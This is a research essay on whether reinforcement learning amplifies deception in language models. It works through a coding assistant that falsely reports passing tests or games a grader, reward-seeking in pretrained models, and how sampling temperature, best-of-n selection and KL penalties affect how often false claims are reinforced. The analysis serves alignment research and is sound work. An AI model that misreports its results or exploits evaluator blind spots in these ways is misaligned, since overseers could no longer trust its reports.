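Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* originally described reward as reinforcing the computations that had led to it. If reward did only that, the habit reply would be very strong, because an honest mistake involves no computation about misleading anyone that could be reinforced. Turner withdrew the claim in a note on 15 November 2022, saying that it "is not true in general". He rewrote the essay to say that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations, and so carves "cognitive grooves" into the network. In the comments he called his earlier emphasis imprecise or wrong, though probably often roughly accurate.

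A single connection in a network is enough to see why the old claim fails. Let f be a feature that equals 1 when the evaluator cannot see the test output, and let w be the weight that connects it to the logit of the word "passed". Suppose w is zero, so the feature plays no part in choosing the word. The assistant writes "passed" by accident and gets an advantage of A. With π as the word's probability and η as the learning rate, the update changes the weight by

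Δw = η A (1 − π) f,

which is not zero. The assistant is now a little more likely to write "passed" when the evaluator cannot see the output, and no part of the network had made that connection before.

The same update also strengthens the connections from every other active feature, such as the length of the session or the language of the code, so one accident doesn't single out the evaluator's blindness. Varied oversight separates it from the other features, because those active in all episodes gain weight when false claims succeed and lose it when they fail, whereas f gains weight from the successes but is inactive during the failures and so loses none.

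A policy-gradient update readily adds a missing link between things the network already represents, but when several links in a row are missing, it adds them slowly or not at all. Suppose the path from f to "passed" runs through an intermediate unit, and both connections are zero. The derivative for each connection is proportional to the other's weight, so both derivatives are zero and neither connection changes. In a real network, weights are rarely exactly zero, so such a path would usually grow slowly.

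This fits a footnote in which Turner suggests that a network learns more easily when it can build on concepts it already has. For example, someone who already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can learn to run from large furry animals in general. He supports this with the example and a theoretical argument that networks learn faster when new behaviour resembles what they have already acquired, but no experiment. If he is right, whether a model has the concepts that deception uses matters more than whether it has ever deceived anyone. A model that has read novels, court reports and office gossip very probably has the concepts of a reader who won't notice and of somebody covering up a mistake. The correction weakens the claim that the bottleneck limits what a model can learn at all, but not the claim that it limits how fast the model learns to deceive.

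### Several motives behind one action

When a false report earns reward, the features that were active while the model wrote it affect what the update strengthens. Riché, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) build on this in *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, arguing that training explores motivations as well as actions, and that rewards constrain motivations much less because several can produce the same action. For example, a model that is being nice and a model that is "being deceptively nice" behave alike in training and earn the same reward. By motivations they mean high-level features of the network that characterise the writer more than the situation, and they make no claim about whether the model feels desires.

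In the coding example, the assistant might write "the test passed" out of carelessness, or because it has noticed that nobody can check. The text and the reward are the same either way. Riché and colleagues suggest that developers could influence which motive accompanies the rewarded answers, for example through prompts or by discarding some rollouts. They think a model that stumbles on a loophole while trying to help in a confusing environment will generalise differently from one that sees itself as having found an exploit. They also warn that, because different motives can earn the same reward, a model that understood its training could produce high-scoring answers that express its existing motives, so that training entrenches them.

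The claim that reward cannot distinguish between motives holds only while the motives lead to equally successful actions. Suppose 1% of false reports are deliberate and the rest careless. If both fool the evaluator equally often, the deliberate ones also make up 1% of the rewarded false reports, and training does not favour them. If the deliberate ones succeed 90% of the time and the careless ones 30%, the deliberate share of the rewarded false reports is about 3%. If each round of training reproduced false reports in proportion to their success, the deliberate ones would be the majority after five rounds. Real updates are much smaller, but they push in the same direction. Christiano gave a general reason to expect this in his comments under Turner's essay. He argued that for a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world, choosing actions because they should lead to reward tends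 to beat trying to complete the task, so gradient descent will usually select for it over time.

Riché and colleagues cite some suggestive evidence. Narrow training on bad examples can make a model misbehave widely, but much less so if the examples are framed as educational. Training on correct outcomes can still increase reward hacking when the reasoning that led to them dwells on exploits. This second result bears most directly on the proposal, because the reasoning affected what the model learned even though the rewarded outcome was fine. But that reasoning was part of the sampled text, so training may have reinforced the words without any motive behind them. Riché and colleagues concede that no result cleanly separates exploring motives from exploring actions, and that self-perception might have no effect of its own.

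They also cite inoculation prompting, which *Kajetan Dymkiewicz's Shortform* describes as pairing examples of an unwanted trait with a prompt that explicitly asks for it. In their view, a model that cheats on request sees itself differently from one that cheats unasked, and this changes what it learns. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains the technique without motives: the special prompt becomes the trigger for the bad behaviour, and ordinary prompts don't contain it. An experiment in *Countdown-Code* (2026) fits this simpler account. Two Qwen models trained with an extra line in the prompt exploited a loophole in nearly every attempt, but almost stopped when the line was removed. The paper concludes that the behaviour depended on the prompt and was not deeply internalized. However, the experiment measured only the cheating, while the proposal about motives mainly concerns what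 else a model learns when it learns to cheat.

A reader commenting on the proposal asked how shaping motives could prevent pretence, since a pretending model already earns high reward. The reply was that pressure towards pretence comes from blocking actions that score well, and that changing the motive leaves those actions available. This explains why training might not push a model towards pretence, but does little to explain what would happen to a model that already pretends. If the evaluator prefers misleading answers, leaving the high-scoring actions available also leaves the false report available, and the assistant could keep misleading its evaluator even if its motives were good.

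## What deception pretrained models bring to training

Premise 3 concerns what the starting model does, since training samples a model's behavior rather than its knowledge. The common reply that language models know a great deal about lying is therefore true but doesn't refute the premise.

Suppose a developer asks the coding assistant to list the ways a report could conceal a failed test. A good list shows that the model knows about deception. If the developer tells it to write such a report and the result is convincing, the model is also able to deceive. To find out whether it has a tendency to deceive, the developer has to give it a repository with a bug, ask for a fix and a report, and see what it writes when the test fails. The same policy produces all three responses, but it could write a convincing false report 95 times in 100 when told to and only once in 100,000 when not asked.

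Only the tendency sets the sampling rate directly. If D is the distribution of training prompts and M(x) is the set of misleading answers to prompt x, then

sampling rate = E[ Σ π(y | x) over y in M(x) ], with x drawn from D.

Requests for lies rarely appear in D, so this formula has no term for a model's skill at fulfilling them. Researchers have found a similar gap between knowing and doing in simple decision problems, where a language model correctly describes what would work and then does something else.

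Ability still matters, because training reinforces only the lies that succeed. Suppose two models each make a false claim in one report out of 1,000. One contradicts itself and fools the evaluator 20% of the time, while the other stays consistent and succeeds 80% of the time. Over 100,000 reports, the clumsy model is rewarded for about 20 lies and the skilful one for about 80. If the evaluator scores a detected lie lower than an honest admission, the clumsy model's other 80 or so lies also push it toward honesty.

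### The smile and the reward button

The best-known argument that pretraining removes the exploration bottleneck comes from a forum thread Turner started in 2022. He asked what would go wrong if someone trained a large pretrained network with good exploration methods by pressing a reward button whenever its activities made them smile. One commenter answered that a pretrained model needs no exploration to learn that pressing the button itself yields more reward than doing what people want, since even GPT-3, then two years old, would give that answer if asked. According to the commenter, the model would only need to explore acting on the analogy between its own situation and what its training data contained about reinforcement learning and AI disasters.

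The objection in the thread was that this is a fact the model can predict, not a motive in its policy. People know about the reward circuits in their brains, but most don't organise their lives around stimulating them.

The answer to the objection was a hypothetical case in which the model starts with no motive. Its input describes its surroundings and past actions. Because its training data included accounts of systems trained to make people smile, it assigns some probability to this being such a case, and so predicts that its next action will be to try to press the reward button. The attempt succeeds, training reinforces it, and the model becomes an agent that presses reward buttons.

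The story is persuasive because a pretrained language model has no separate policy that could ignore its predictions. A person can predict that an embezzler will falsify the accounts without falsifying any, but when a program samples from a language model's prediction of what the embezzler writes next, it outputs the false accounts. The objection is therefore much weaker against a freshly pretrained model than against a person, or against a system that keeps its model of the world separate from its choice of actions. It becomes somewhat stronger after developers tune the model to answer as one particular assistant, because the model then mostly predicts what that assistant would write. The commenter said that patterns from pretraining still tend to dominate in some kinds of situations, even after a lot of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

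The thread also included a more general version that doesn't need a button. In many episodes, a language model is mainly predicting text, so an action that earns reward is more likely to come from something it has read than from random trial. Training would then work largely by selecting which people, or kinds of people, the model imitates. The coding assistant could imitate contractors who sign off unfinished work, students who invent the last column of a lab report, or the many engineers who say that the test failed.

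This explains how a pretrained model could produce deception, but not how often it would. The rate depends on how much probability the model gives to the contractor, and we can't infer that probability from GPT-3's ability to explain what a reward button does. Much writing about deception also describes it from outside, as in court judgments or advice to managers, and a model that continues such a text will tend to expose the cover-up instead of committing one. But plenty of text misleads without being labelled as deceptive. In the training data, a padded CV or a cheerful progress report is an ordinary example of its genre, and the coding assistant's own report belongs to one of the genres where such padding is common.

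### Turner's change of mind

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner considered why an agent early in training wouldn't think that putting trash away leads to reward, and then have that thought reinforced. He replied that if the agent put trash away in a blue room, nobody would expect it to think that doing so would make the wall blue, and he asked why anyone should expect the thought about reward.

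In a note added in 2025, Turner wrote that in 2022 he hadn't understood that language-model pretraining would allow such thoughts early in reinforcement learning. He said that training on human feedback might well reinforce them, but that the question "still comes down to empirics". The parallel fails for a pretrained model because it is far more likely to produce the thought about reward than the thought about the wall. The people whose writing it has read constantly write about doing things for marks, bonuses and approval, and hardly ever about tidying a room in order to have a blue wall.

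In comments on a forum page copied in September 2026, Turner called this his main mistake. He had flagged the effect of pretraining as an open question, but remarked that flagging a known unknown "doesn't stop it from blowing up your reasoning". He now thinks that reward might in practice become a primary aim of AI agents. He stands by his theoretical claim that nothing in the equations guarantees this, since some people know about their own reinforcement signals and don't pursue them. He also keeps much the same picture of training, in which a model that already has concepts of reward can make decisions based on reward, and training can reinforce it for doing so.

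So the model has the concept of reward, at least, from the start. It is harder to establish whether the model acts on that concept before reinforcement learning, because a model that pursues the task and a model that pursues the score usually behave alike. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the familiar example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin always placed at the right-hand end of the level, and learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. To distinguish the two kinds of model, the paper uses training on synthetic documents to give a model contrasting beliefs about what the scoring favours. If the model changes its behaviour to match those beliefs, they are guiding it.

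Turner, apparently discussing the same work, found it convincing and noted that before reinforcement learning, the models' beliefs about the reward model could not redirect them in this way. If that is right, these models started with the knowledge but had little or no tendency to use it. This supports the 2022 thread's objection as a description of the starting model. The objection is less comforting as a prediction, because Turner takes the same work as evidence that reward-seeking appeared later. Reward-seeking overlaps only partly with deception.

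### Evidence of ability

Thilo Hagendorff (2024), in *Deception abilities emerged in large language models*, gave models short written scenarios in which misleading someone was the sensible choice, such as when a burglar wants to know which room holds the valuables. GPT-4 chose the deceptive option in about 99% of the simple scenarios. In harder ones, where the other person expected to be deceived, it did so in about 71% when it reasoned step by step. Since the scenarios made deception the obvious means to a given end, these results show that the model could deceive, but not that it would do so in other situations, such as when reporting failed tests.

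Later models are much better at changing people's minds. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Persuasion need not involve falsehood, so this finding doesn't show how often a model would mislead a rater unasked, but it is relevant to how often a misleading answer would succeed. A model that can talk people into donating can probably also talk a human rater into accepting a weak explanation for a missing test log. Persuasion has no effect on a checking program that runs the test, so this skill raises the reward for deception only where a person, or a model trained to predict a person's judgement, gives the score.

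### Evidence of tendency

The trading experiment that Shkolnikov adapted comes from *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023). In that version, GPT-4 was under pressure to make money and knew that management would disapprove of using an insider tip. It used the tip anyway and then hid its real reason for the trade from its manager. No one had told it to deceive, so this is evidence of a tendency to do so. But the researchers had built the situation to bring deception out, and ordinary training prompts rarely combine an insider tip with pressure to make money.

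Figures from ordinary use give a better idea of how often models deceive. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported deception rates for a large set of conversations representative of real ChatGPT traffic. It counted a response as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or what the model had done. By this measure, 4.8% of responses from o3, its earlier reasoning model, were deceptive, compared with 2.1% from GPT-5 with reasoning switched on. If training prompts produced deceptive responses at the same rates, a group of eight rollouts would contain at least one about a third of the time for o3 and about a sixth of the time for GPT-5.

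These rates are far too high for sampling to be a bottleneck, but both models had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, which may have produced some of the deception. The rates therefore can't show how much pretraining alone contributed. This doesn't matter for a developer who starts a new round of training from a finished model, because that model is the starting policy. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, which found deception on two tasks before further reinforcement, is more relevant to a developer who starts from a model trained only by pretraining and imitation.

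OpenAI also reported a test in which it removed the images from questions about charts. o3 still confidently described the missing images 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. Some would call this hallucination. *AI Deception* distinguishes hallucination from deception partly on the grounds that a hallucinating system gains nothing from the reader's response. That distinction is hard to maintain during training. If the evaluator gives marks for a made-up description of the missing chart, the model has benefited from the evaluator's false belief, and the update will strengthen the behavior.

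### Rare on average, common after a failure

o3 misled users in about one response in twenty across ordinary traffic, but usually gave a confident answer when the image was missing. OpenAI measured the two things differently, so the numbers don't divide neatly. Still, they suggest how misleading an average can be. A model's overall rate of deception is a weighted sum over situations:

P(misleading) = Σ P(c) × P(misleading | c), over situations c.

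Suppose the coding assistant makes a false claim in one report out of 10,000. The earlier run of 2.05 million rollouts would then be expected to produce about 205 false claims. If every prompt carries the same risk, these fall on about 200 of the 7,500 prompts. If the risk is instead confined to the 75 prompts where the evaluator can't see the test fail, and the assistant lies in 1% of its reports on those, the overall rate and expected total are the same, but each of the 75 prompts gets nearly three false claims on average. The effects of repeated false claims on the same prompt add up even without transfer between prompts, so the concentrated risk is more dangerous.

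It is also easy to miss beforehand. An auditor who draws 8,192 reports on randomly chosen prompts would have a 44% chance of seeing no false claims. The same number of reports on the 75 risky prompts would contain about 82 false claims. Tests of premise 3 should therefore start with tasks on which the model fails and the evaluator cannot detect the failure.

*AI Deception* groups the causes of deception in a similar way. Deception requires an incentive, which can come from imitating human data as well as from flawed rewards, and the capability to perceive, plan and act. A contextual trigger then brings the behaviour out, such as a gap in supervision, a situation unlike those the model trained on, or pressure from the environment. The survey claims that a system with enough capability and incentive "inevitably" deceives when triggered. This is too strong if it means every time, since GPT-5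 mostly didn't invent the missing charts. It is sensible, though, to think that the trigger may explain more of the variation in deception than any fixed trait of the model does.

Training prompts contain these triggers more often than everyday prompts do. Developers choose tasks near the limit of what the model can do, because a group of rollouts that all succeed or all fail may teach it nothing. If the model fails half its training tasks and the evaluator reads only its report, then in half its episodes it is in the situation where a writer it might be imitating would be most tempted to make a false claim. The model won't necessarily make one, but measurements of its honesty in everyday conversation will tend to understate how often it makes false claims in training.

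### What reasoning adds

Many models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and the training program samples this text along with the answer. A possibility that almost never appears in a report written straight off may come up in the reasoning first. Suppose the assistant notes in 1% of its rollouts that nobody will see the test log, and makes a false claim in 20% of those. Without the note, it makes one in 10,000. The overall rate is

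0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0021,

about 21 times the rate without any such thought, although the thought itself is rare.

The longer a model reasons, the more chances it has to think of deceiving. If each sentence has a one in 1,000 chance of raising the idea, it will come up in about 18% of 200-sentence chains. Hagendorff found that step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4 better at the harder kind of deception, so reasoning may make lies more successful as well as more frequent.

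Reasoning can also make deception less likely. A model that notices the log is hidden may go on to write that the user needs to know about the failure anyway, and a model that would have added "all tests passed" out of habit may catch the error when it reviews what it ran. Whether reasoning raises or lowers the rate of deception depends on what the model usually concludes after considering it. In the example, reasoning would lower the rate if the assistant lied in fewer than one in 10,000 of the cases where it noted that the log was hidden.

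When the evaluator rewards a lie that began in the assistant's reasoning, the update applies to the whole rollout, including the reasoning. The assistant becomes more likely to notice that the log is hidden, and more likely to exploit this when it notices. If both probabilities double, the rate of deliberate false claims quadruples.

Persuaded by the case for reward-pressing, one participant in the 2022 thread came to favour training only the thought processes of models that reason in writing, without rewarding outcomes. In the coding example, the trainer would reward sound debugging instead of reports of passed tests. This removes the direct reward for lying, but the evaluator must be able to tell sound reasoning from reasoning that merely looks sound, so the original difficulty recurs in judging the written reasoning.

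### Where the prior offers little help

Premise 3 still holds in some cases. Developers can train for honesty before or while they train for results. OpenAI gave GPT-5 tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them, which probably accounts for much of the fall from 86.7% to 9% on the missing charts. If an evaluator sometimes prefers the lie, a lower starting rate delays its reinforcement. A model that begins at one false claim in 1,000 will produce at least one in about 0.8% of groups of eight, compared with 7.7% for a model that begins at one in 100.

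Honesty training can lower the rate of false claims without eliminating them. In a run of 2.05 million rollouts, the expected number of false claims drops below one only if the rate is below about one in two million. If the rate starts at one in 100, honesty training would have to cut it by a factor of 20,000, and the largest reduction OpenAI reported was about tenfold. The training would also have to work in situations it didn't cover, and a model that has learned to say that a chart is missing won't necessarily say that its own repair failed.

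The need to sample a deceptive strategy before reinforcing it is the greatest obstacle when the deception depends on the quirks of one evaluator. Human text is full of people flattering, making excuses, blaming their tools and calling half-finished work done, but it contains nothing about a reward model trained last month. Suppose this reward model gives high scores to any report with a table headed "Verification log", even when the entries are invented. Pretraining gives the assistant no reason to invent such a table for this evaluator, so it may have to find the trick by chance. If the table also needs four columns and a made-up checksum to earn any reward, the training run could easily end before the assistant produces one. Turner has changed his mind about pretraining but still describes reward-seeking as an exploration issue.

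This protection can disappear quickly once the evaluator's workings appear in the model's context. A coding agent that can open the grading script can read that it looks only for the word "passed", instead of having to discover this by trial. Programmers have also written a great deal about how to satisfy a badly written check. Papers and forum posts about the weaknesses of reward models will also end up in later pretraining data, so the next model may learn about some flaws in pretraining that its predecessor could only have found by chance.

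## How temperature, best-of-n selection and regularisation change what gets sampled

The same model can produce a misleading report once in a billion attempts under one set of training settings and once in a million under another. Pretraining and fine-tuning determine the probability of each next token, but the sampling program can flatten or sharpen those probabilities before choosing a token. The developer may also keep only the best of several answers, and the training objective may penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. Premise 3 is therefore a claim about both a model and its settings, and the results of an audit at one temperature can be badly wrong for a training run at another.

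### Temperature and rare choices

At temperature T, the sampling program raises each token's probability p(v) to the power 1/T, then divides by the total so that the results sum to one:

q_T(v) = p(v)^(1/T) / Σ_u p(u)^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the token distribution unchanged, a higher one flattens it and a lower one sharpens it. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Internalize the Temperature* that the tokens keep their ranking and that the support, the set of tokens with nonzero probability, stays the same.

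Suppose the coding assistant has to choose between "failed", with probability 0.999, and "passed", with probability 0.001. At T = 1.5, the formula turns these into 0.9993 and 0.01, and dividing by their sum gives "passed" a probability of 0.0099. At T = 0.7, the probability of "passed" falls to about 0.00005.

The effect compounds if a deceptive plan needs several unlikely choices. The table shows one such choice, then three in a row. The last column gives the chance that a 200-token report contains no ordinary slips, such as a wrong file name, assuming each token has a 0.001 risk of one.

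| Temperature | One rare choice | Three rare choices | 200 tokens without a slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.00005 | 1.4 × 10^-13 | 99% |
| 1.0 | 0.001 | 1.0 × 10^-9 | 82% |
| 1.2 | 0.0032 | 3.1 × 10^-8 | 53% |
| 1.5 | 0.0099 | 9.7 × 10^-7 | 14% |

Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 makes the single choice about ten times as likely and the three-step plan almost a thousand times as likely. The plan's increase is this large only if every step is rare. In the earlier example, the first misleading move appears in one report in 100 and each later move follows half the time. The same temperature change takes that plan from one report in 400 to about one in 90, because the later moves are even choices, which stay even at any temperature.

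The program applies the same temperature to every token, so raising it also makes unwanted choices more likely. The problem is worse with real vocabularies, which contain thousands of unsuitable tokens. If 10,000 of them share a total probability of 0.001, T = 1.5 raises that total to about 18%, and a report soon becomes incoherent.

A garbled report is unlikely to fool anyone, so the highest temperature is not always the best for sampling lies that work. The rate of otherwise clean reports with a false claim, found by multiplying the columns for one rare choice and for no slips, is 0.0008 at T = 1.0, 0.0017 at T = 1.2 and 0.0014 at T = 1.5. For the three-step plan, however, the rate is still rising at T = 1.5.

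Varying the temperature within an answer avoids some of this trade-off. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to choose its own temperature as it writes, using the same reward that trains its answers. On mathematics problems, the model learned to use high temperatures where the reasoning was uncertain and low ones for calculations and final answers. If the evaluator rewarded false claims, a model trained this way could presumably learn to raise the temperature just where it chooses between "failed" and "passed".

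Other settings can cancel the effect of temperature. Many sampling programs use top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches p and discards the rest. Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained with p set to 0.95 in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*. At that setting, "failed" alone exceeds the threshold, so the program would never draw "passed", even at T = 1.5. But the cutoff does not protect against false claims in general, because "passed" would survive it on any prompt where the model gives "failed" a probability below 95%.

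### Selecting the best of n

Temperature takes no account of reward. In best-of-n selection, the program draws n answers and the evaluator's scores decide which one to keep. If the evaluator always ranks the false claim first, the program keeps a false claim whenever at least one of the n answers contains one, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a model samples n = 64 answers independently and each has probability p = 0.001 of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 6.2%. If the evaluator always ranks false answers last, best-of-n selection keeps a false answer only when all 64 are false.

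Selection alone doesn't change the model, but developers can train it on the answers they keep. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) cites Llama 2, a language model from Meta, as an example. Suppose the training is perfect, so the new model makes false claims in exactly 6.2% of its reports. A second round of best-of-64 would then keep a false claim 98% of the time.

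Each round raises the honest share to the power n. Here, two rounds of best-of-64 reduce it from 0.999 to 0.999^64 and then to 0.999^4096, which is equivalent to selecting once from 4,096 answers. In general, k rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to selecting once from n^k answers. Beirami and colleagues' formula for the best-of-n policy implies the same for any ranking of answers. If a fraction F of the model's answers score no higher than some level, the kept answer also scores no higher than that level with probability F^n after one round and F^(n^k) after k perfect rounds. With best-of-64, a false claim that starts at one in a million would reach 23% after three rounds and near certainty after four.

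However, perfect training is a strong assumption. If the developer keeps one answer for each of 7,500 prompts, a false claim that the model makes in one of every 1,000 answers appears in about 465 of the kept answers, enough for the model to learn from. At one in a million, the expected number is 0.48, and there is a 62% chance that the kept answers contain no false claims. False claims would then be about as rare at the start of the second round as they were at the start of the first. Repeated selection quickly amplifies a lie, but only after the model has produced it.

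Researchers measure how far selection moves a policy with the KL divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers drawn from the new policy π, where π_ref is the reference policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Papers commonly give the KL divergence of best-of-n from the original policy as

log n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 3.17 nats for n = 64. Beirami and colleagues proved that this is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely answers and the evaluator prefers one, so the true divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that the formula is exact when every answer has its own reward and the rewards follow a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function. Language models come close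 to this if each answer is individually very improbable and scores rarely tie.

Ties make the actual divergence much smaller. If the evaluator gives every honest report the same score and every false claim the same higher score, best-of-64 raises false claims from 0.1% to 6.2% of answers but moves the policy by only 0.20 nats. The divergence is an average over all answers, so it can stay small even when one rare kind of answer becomes 62 times as common.

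Temperature changes how likely the model is to sample each answer, and best-of-n selects among the samples. Neither can produce an answer that had zero probability, but together they can make a rare one much more likely. Sampling at T = 1.5 raises the probability of the false claim from 0.1% to 0.99%, and best-of-64 then raises it to 47%, if we ignore the extra mistakes that the higher temperature causes.

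### What a KL penalty permits

Some developers use the KL divergence to restrain training. They subtract a penalty from the average reward, so that the objective becomes

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the reference policy is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The policy that maximises this objective has a simple form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

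where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. (Mroueh writes β for the inverse of this coefficient.) Suppose a false report scores 1 more than every other answer, and β = 0.1. Its odds rise by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000, so a report that started at one in 100,000 ends up at about 18%.

The penalty keeps the policy from always giving the false report. Doing so would move the policy by log(100,000), or 11.5 nats. At 0.1 per nat, the penalty would be 1.15, more than the extra reward of 1. The outcome is very sensitive to β near this point. Doubling β to 0.2 leaves the false report's probability at about 0.15%, while halving β to 0.05 raises it to 99.98%.

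With a KL penalty, the optimal policy keeps the original odds between answers that earn the same reward, so a false claim that earns the same reward as an honest report would stay as likely relative to that report as it was before training. Without the penalty, the false claim can disappear by chance, because training reinforces whichever high-reward answers it happens to sample. The penalty limits how common a lie becomes when it earns more reward, but it can also preserve a seemingly harmless lie that might earn more reward later.

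The formula describes the optimum of the objective, and a finite run may end far from it. The factor exp(r/β) applies to every answer, including those the policy never samples, but training computes rewards only for sampled answers, and a short run may never sample a report with a probability of one in 100,000. The exploration bottleneck therefore affects whether and how quickly a run approaches the optimum, but doesn't change the optimum itself.

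The difference is largest with weak penalties. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which trained coding agents, used a coefficient β of 0.001. With a reward gap of 1, the optimum multiplies the odds by exp(1000), or about 10^434, which makes even one exact 200-token report with a probability of 10^-44 almost certain. Training runs end long before they get close to this optimum, so with such a small β it is a poor guide to the model the developer will get.

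Resetting the reference policy weakens the restraint further. Liu and colleagues, who ran the 512-rollout experiments described earlier, built on a training method that does this periodically. If a run reached its optimum, made that policy the new reference and then reached the new optimum, the factor of 22,000 would apply twice. A false report with a starting probability of one in 100,000 would end up at 99.98%, the same as if β had been 0.05 from the start.

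### Training makes the samples more alike

Training usually concentrates the policy's probability on fewer options, even when the temperature stays fixed. Researchers track this with entropy, H = −Σ p log p, which is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows as it spreads probability over more options. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) defines entropy collapse as a substantial fall to a very low level, and finds that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, average entropy fell below 0.08 nats per token. A choice between two options has an entropy of 0.08 nats when one has a probability of about 98.5%.

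Yu and colleagues use an approximation from earlier work to explain the fall. If an update changes the logits by Δz, the entropy at that point in the text changes by about

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log p, Δz).

Entropy therefore falls when the update raises the logits of tokens that were already likely. On-policy rollouts consist mostly of such tokens, so rewarding good rollouts usually lowers entropy. The approximation correctly predicted whether entropy rose or fell between neighbouring checkpoints in 95.5% of cases where training had not broken down.

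Whether a loss of entropy protects against deception depends on which answers score well early in training. If the assistant earns most of its reward from honest reports, its false claims may become too rare for training to sample. But if false claims become dominant first, honest reports become rare, and a developer who later repaired the evaluator would have to wait for the assistant to admit a failure before training could reward the admission.

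We can't tell from average entropy which of these has happened. Yu and colleagues trained models with six different objectives and found no consistent relationship between entropy and accuracy. Their models also had higher token entropy in failed solutions than in successful ones, so the lost entropy may have been partly errors and partly alternative solutions. Wu and colleagues found models whose token choices became less certain on average even as their final answers became more alike. In the coding example, an assistant might vary its wording more while always claiming that the test passed.

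Clipping updates in PPO and GRPO also affects what gets sampled. With the 20% limit from the earlier example, a token with probability 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012 before the next batch of rollouts, while one at 0.9 can rise to 1. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves, for random rewards and under certain conditions, that this upper limit reduces entropy and the corresponding limit on decreases raises it. Experiments on mathematical reasoning were consistent with this. With the looser 28% upper limit used in *Guided-RLVR* (2026), the misleading report in the earlier example would need about 35 hits instead of nearly fifty.

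*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports earlier work finding that a higher sampling temperature delays the loss of entropy but does not prevent it. One likely reason is that the model can cancel out a fixed temperature if the training updates use the temperature-adjusted probabilities. For example, it can cancel a temperature of 1.2 by making all its logits 1.2 times as large.

Yang and colleagues therefore tried changing the model itself. They took a model whose entropy had collapsed, trained it to imitate its own distribution at a temperature of 1.2, and then resumed reinforcement learning. With an 8-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems reached 36.6%, compared with 35.9% when they only sampled at 1.2 and 34.3% with ordinary training. The model's ten most likely candidates for each token stayed almost entirely the same, so the change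 mainly made it easier to sample options that had become rare. It would do the same for a false claim that had become rare, raising a probability of one in a million to about one in 100,000.

### Closing off a path at its first step

In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) asked where in an answer the alternatives disappear. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 4, 5, 7 and 9 to make 24. A program can list every valid solution, so they could also count those a model never tried. They grouped solutions by entrance, meaning the first number and first operation.

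In one run, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained with PPO and sampled 320 times on each of 150 test problems. Between steps 50 and 275, its success rate on a single attempt rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, but the average share of valid solutions it found fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. That share had first risen from 9.7% while the model was learning to write answers in a valid format. The range of solutions narrowed similarly in a second run, which used GRPO.

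Zhou and Li measured how the PPO model's probabilities for a set of valid solutions changed between steps 25 and 275. The probabilities fell much more at the start of a solution than later on. Up to the first operation, tokens lost an average of 4.50 nats, which corresponds to becoming about 90 times less likely. After that, they lost an average of only 0.28 nats, or about 1.3 times less likely.

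The model could still complete most of the solutions it no longer started on its own. When given an opening such as "Let me try: 4 *", the late model found a valid solution of the chosen kind 21.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% without the opening. There were 28 groups of solutions that the model had found at step 50 but did not produce in 320 attempts at step 275. Given the opening, it completed these 52.9% of the time. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 increased the share of solutions found by only 1.6 percentage points and lowered single-attempt accuracy from 27.8% to 26.4%.

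If reports behave like arithmetic puzzles, which is uncertain, training on honest reports could stop the assistant from opening with "All tests passed" but leave it just as able to continue a false report from that opening. Its false reports would then be rare only as long as nothing else supplied the opening. A report template that begins "Tests passed:" might supply it, as might a user who asks for a summary of the successful tests. To find out whether training has removed a deceptive habit, developers would need to test the assistant with such openings as well as counting the false reports it writes unprompted.

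This narrowing isn't inevitable. The OLMo-3 models went through supervised fine-tuning and training on preference pairs before reinforcement learning, and the entropy of their first calculation stayed roughly constant, at 1.19, 1.27 and then 1.14 nats. Zhou and Li also fine-tuned a model on several solutions per problem. It found 70.9% of the valid solutions, compared with 26.8% for the late GRPO model, but its single-attempt accuracy was lower, at 33.3% against 42.9%. Training before reinforcement learning therefore affects how many alternatives remain, possibly including deceptive ones.

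### Settings in recent papers

Recent papers often use little or no explicit regularisation. *Guided-RLVR* sets the KL coefficient to zero. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes both the KL penalty and the entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability over more options. *SALT* (2026) also leaves out the bonus but keeps a KL coefficient of 0.001, the same value *LEGO-RL* uses.

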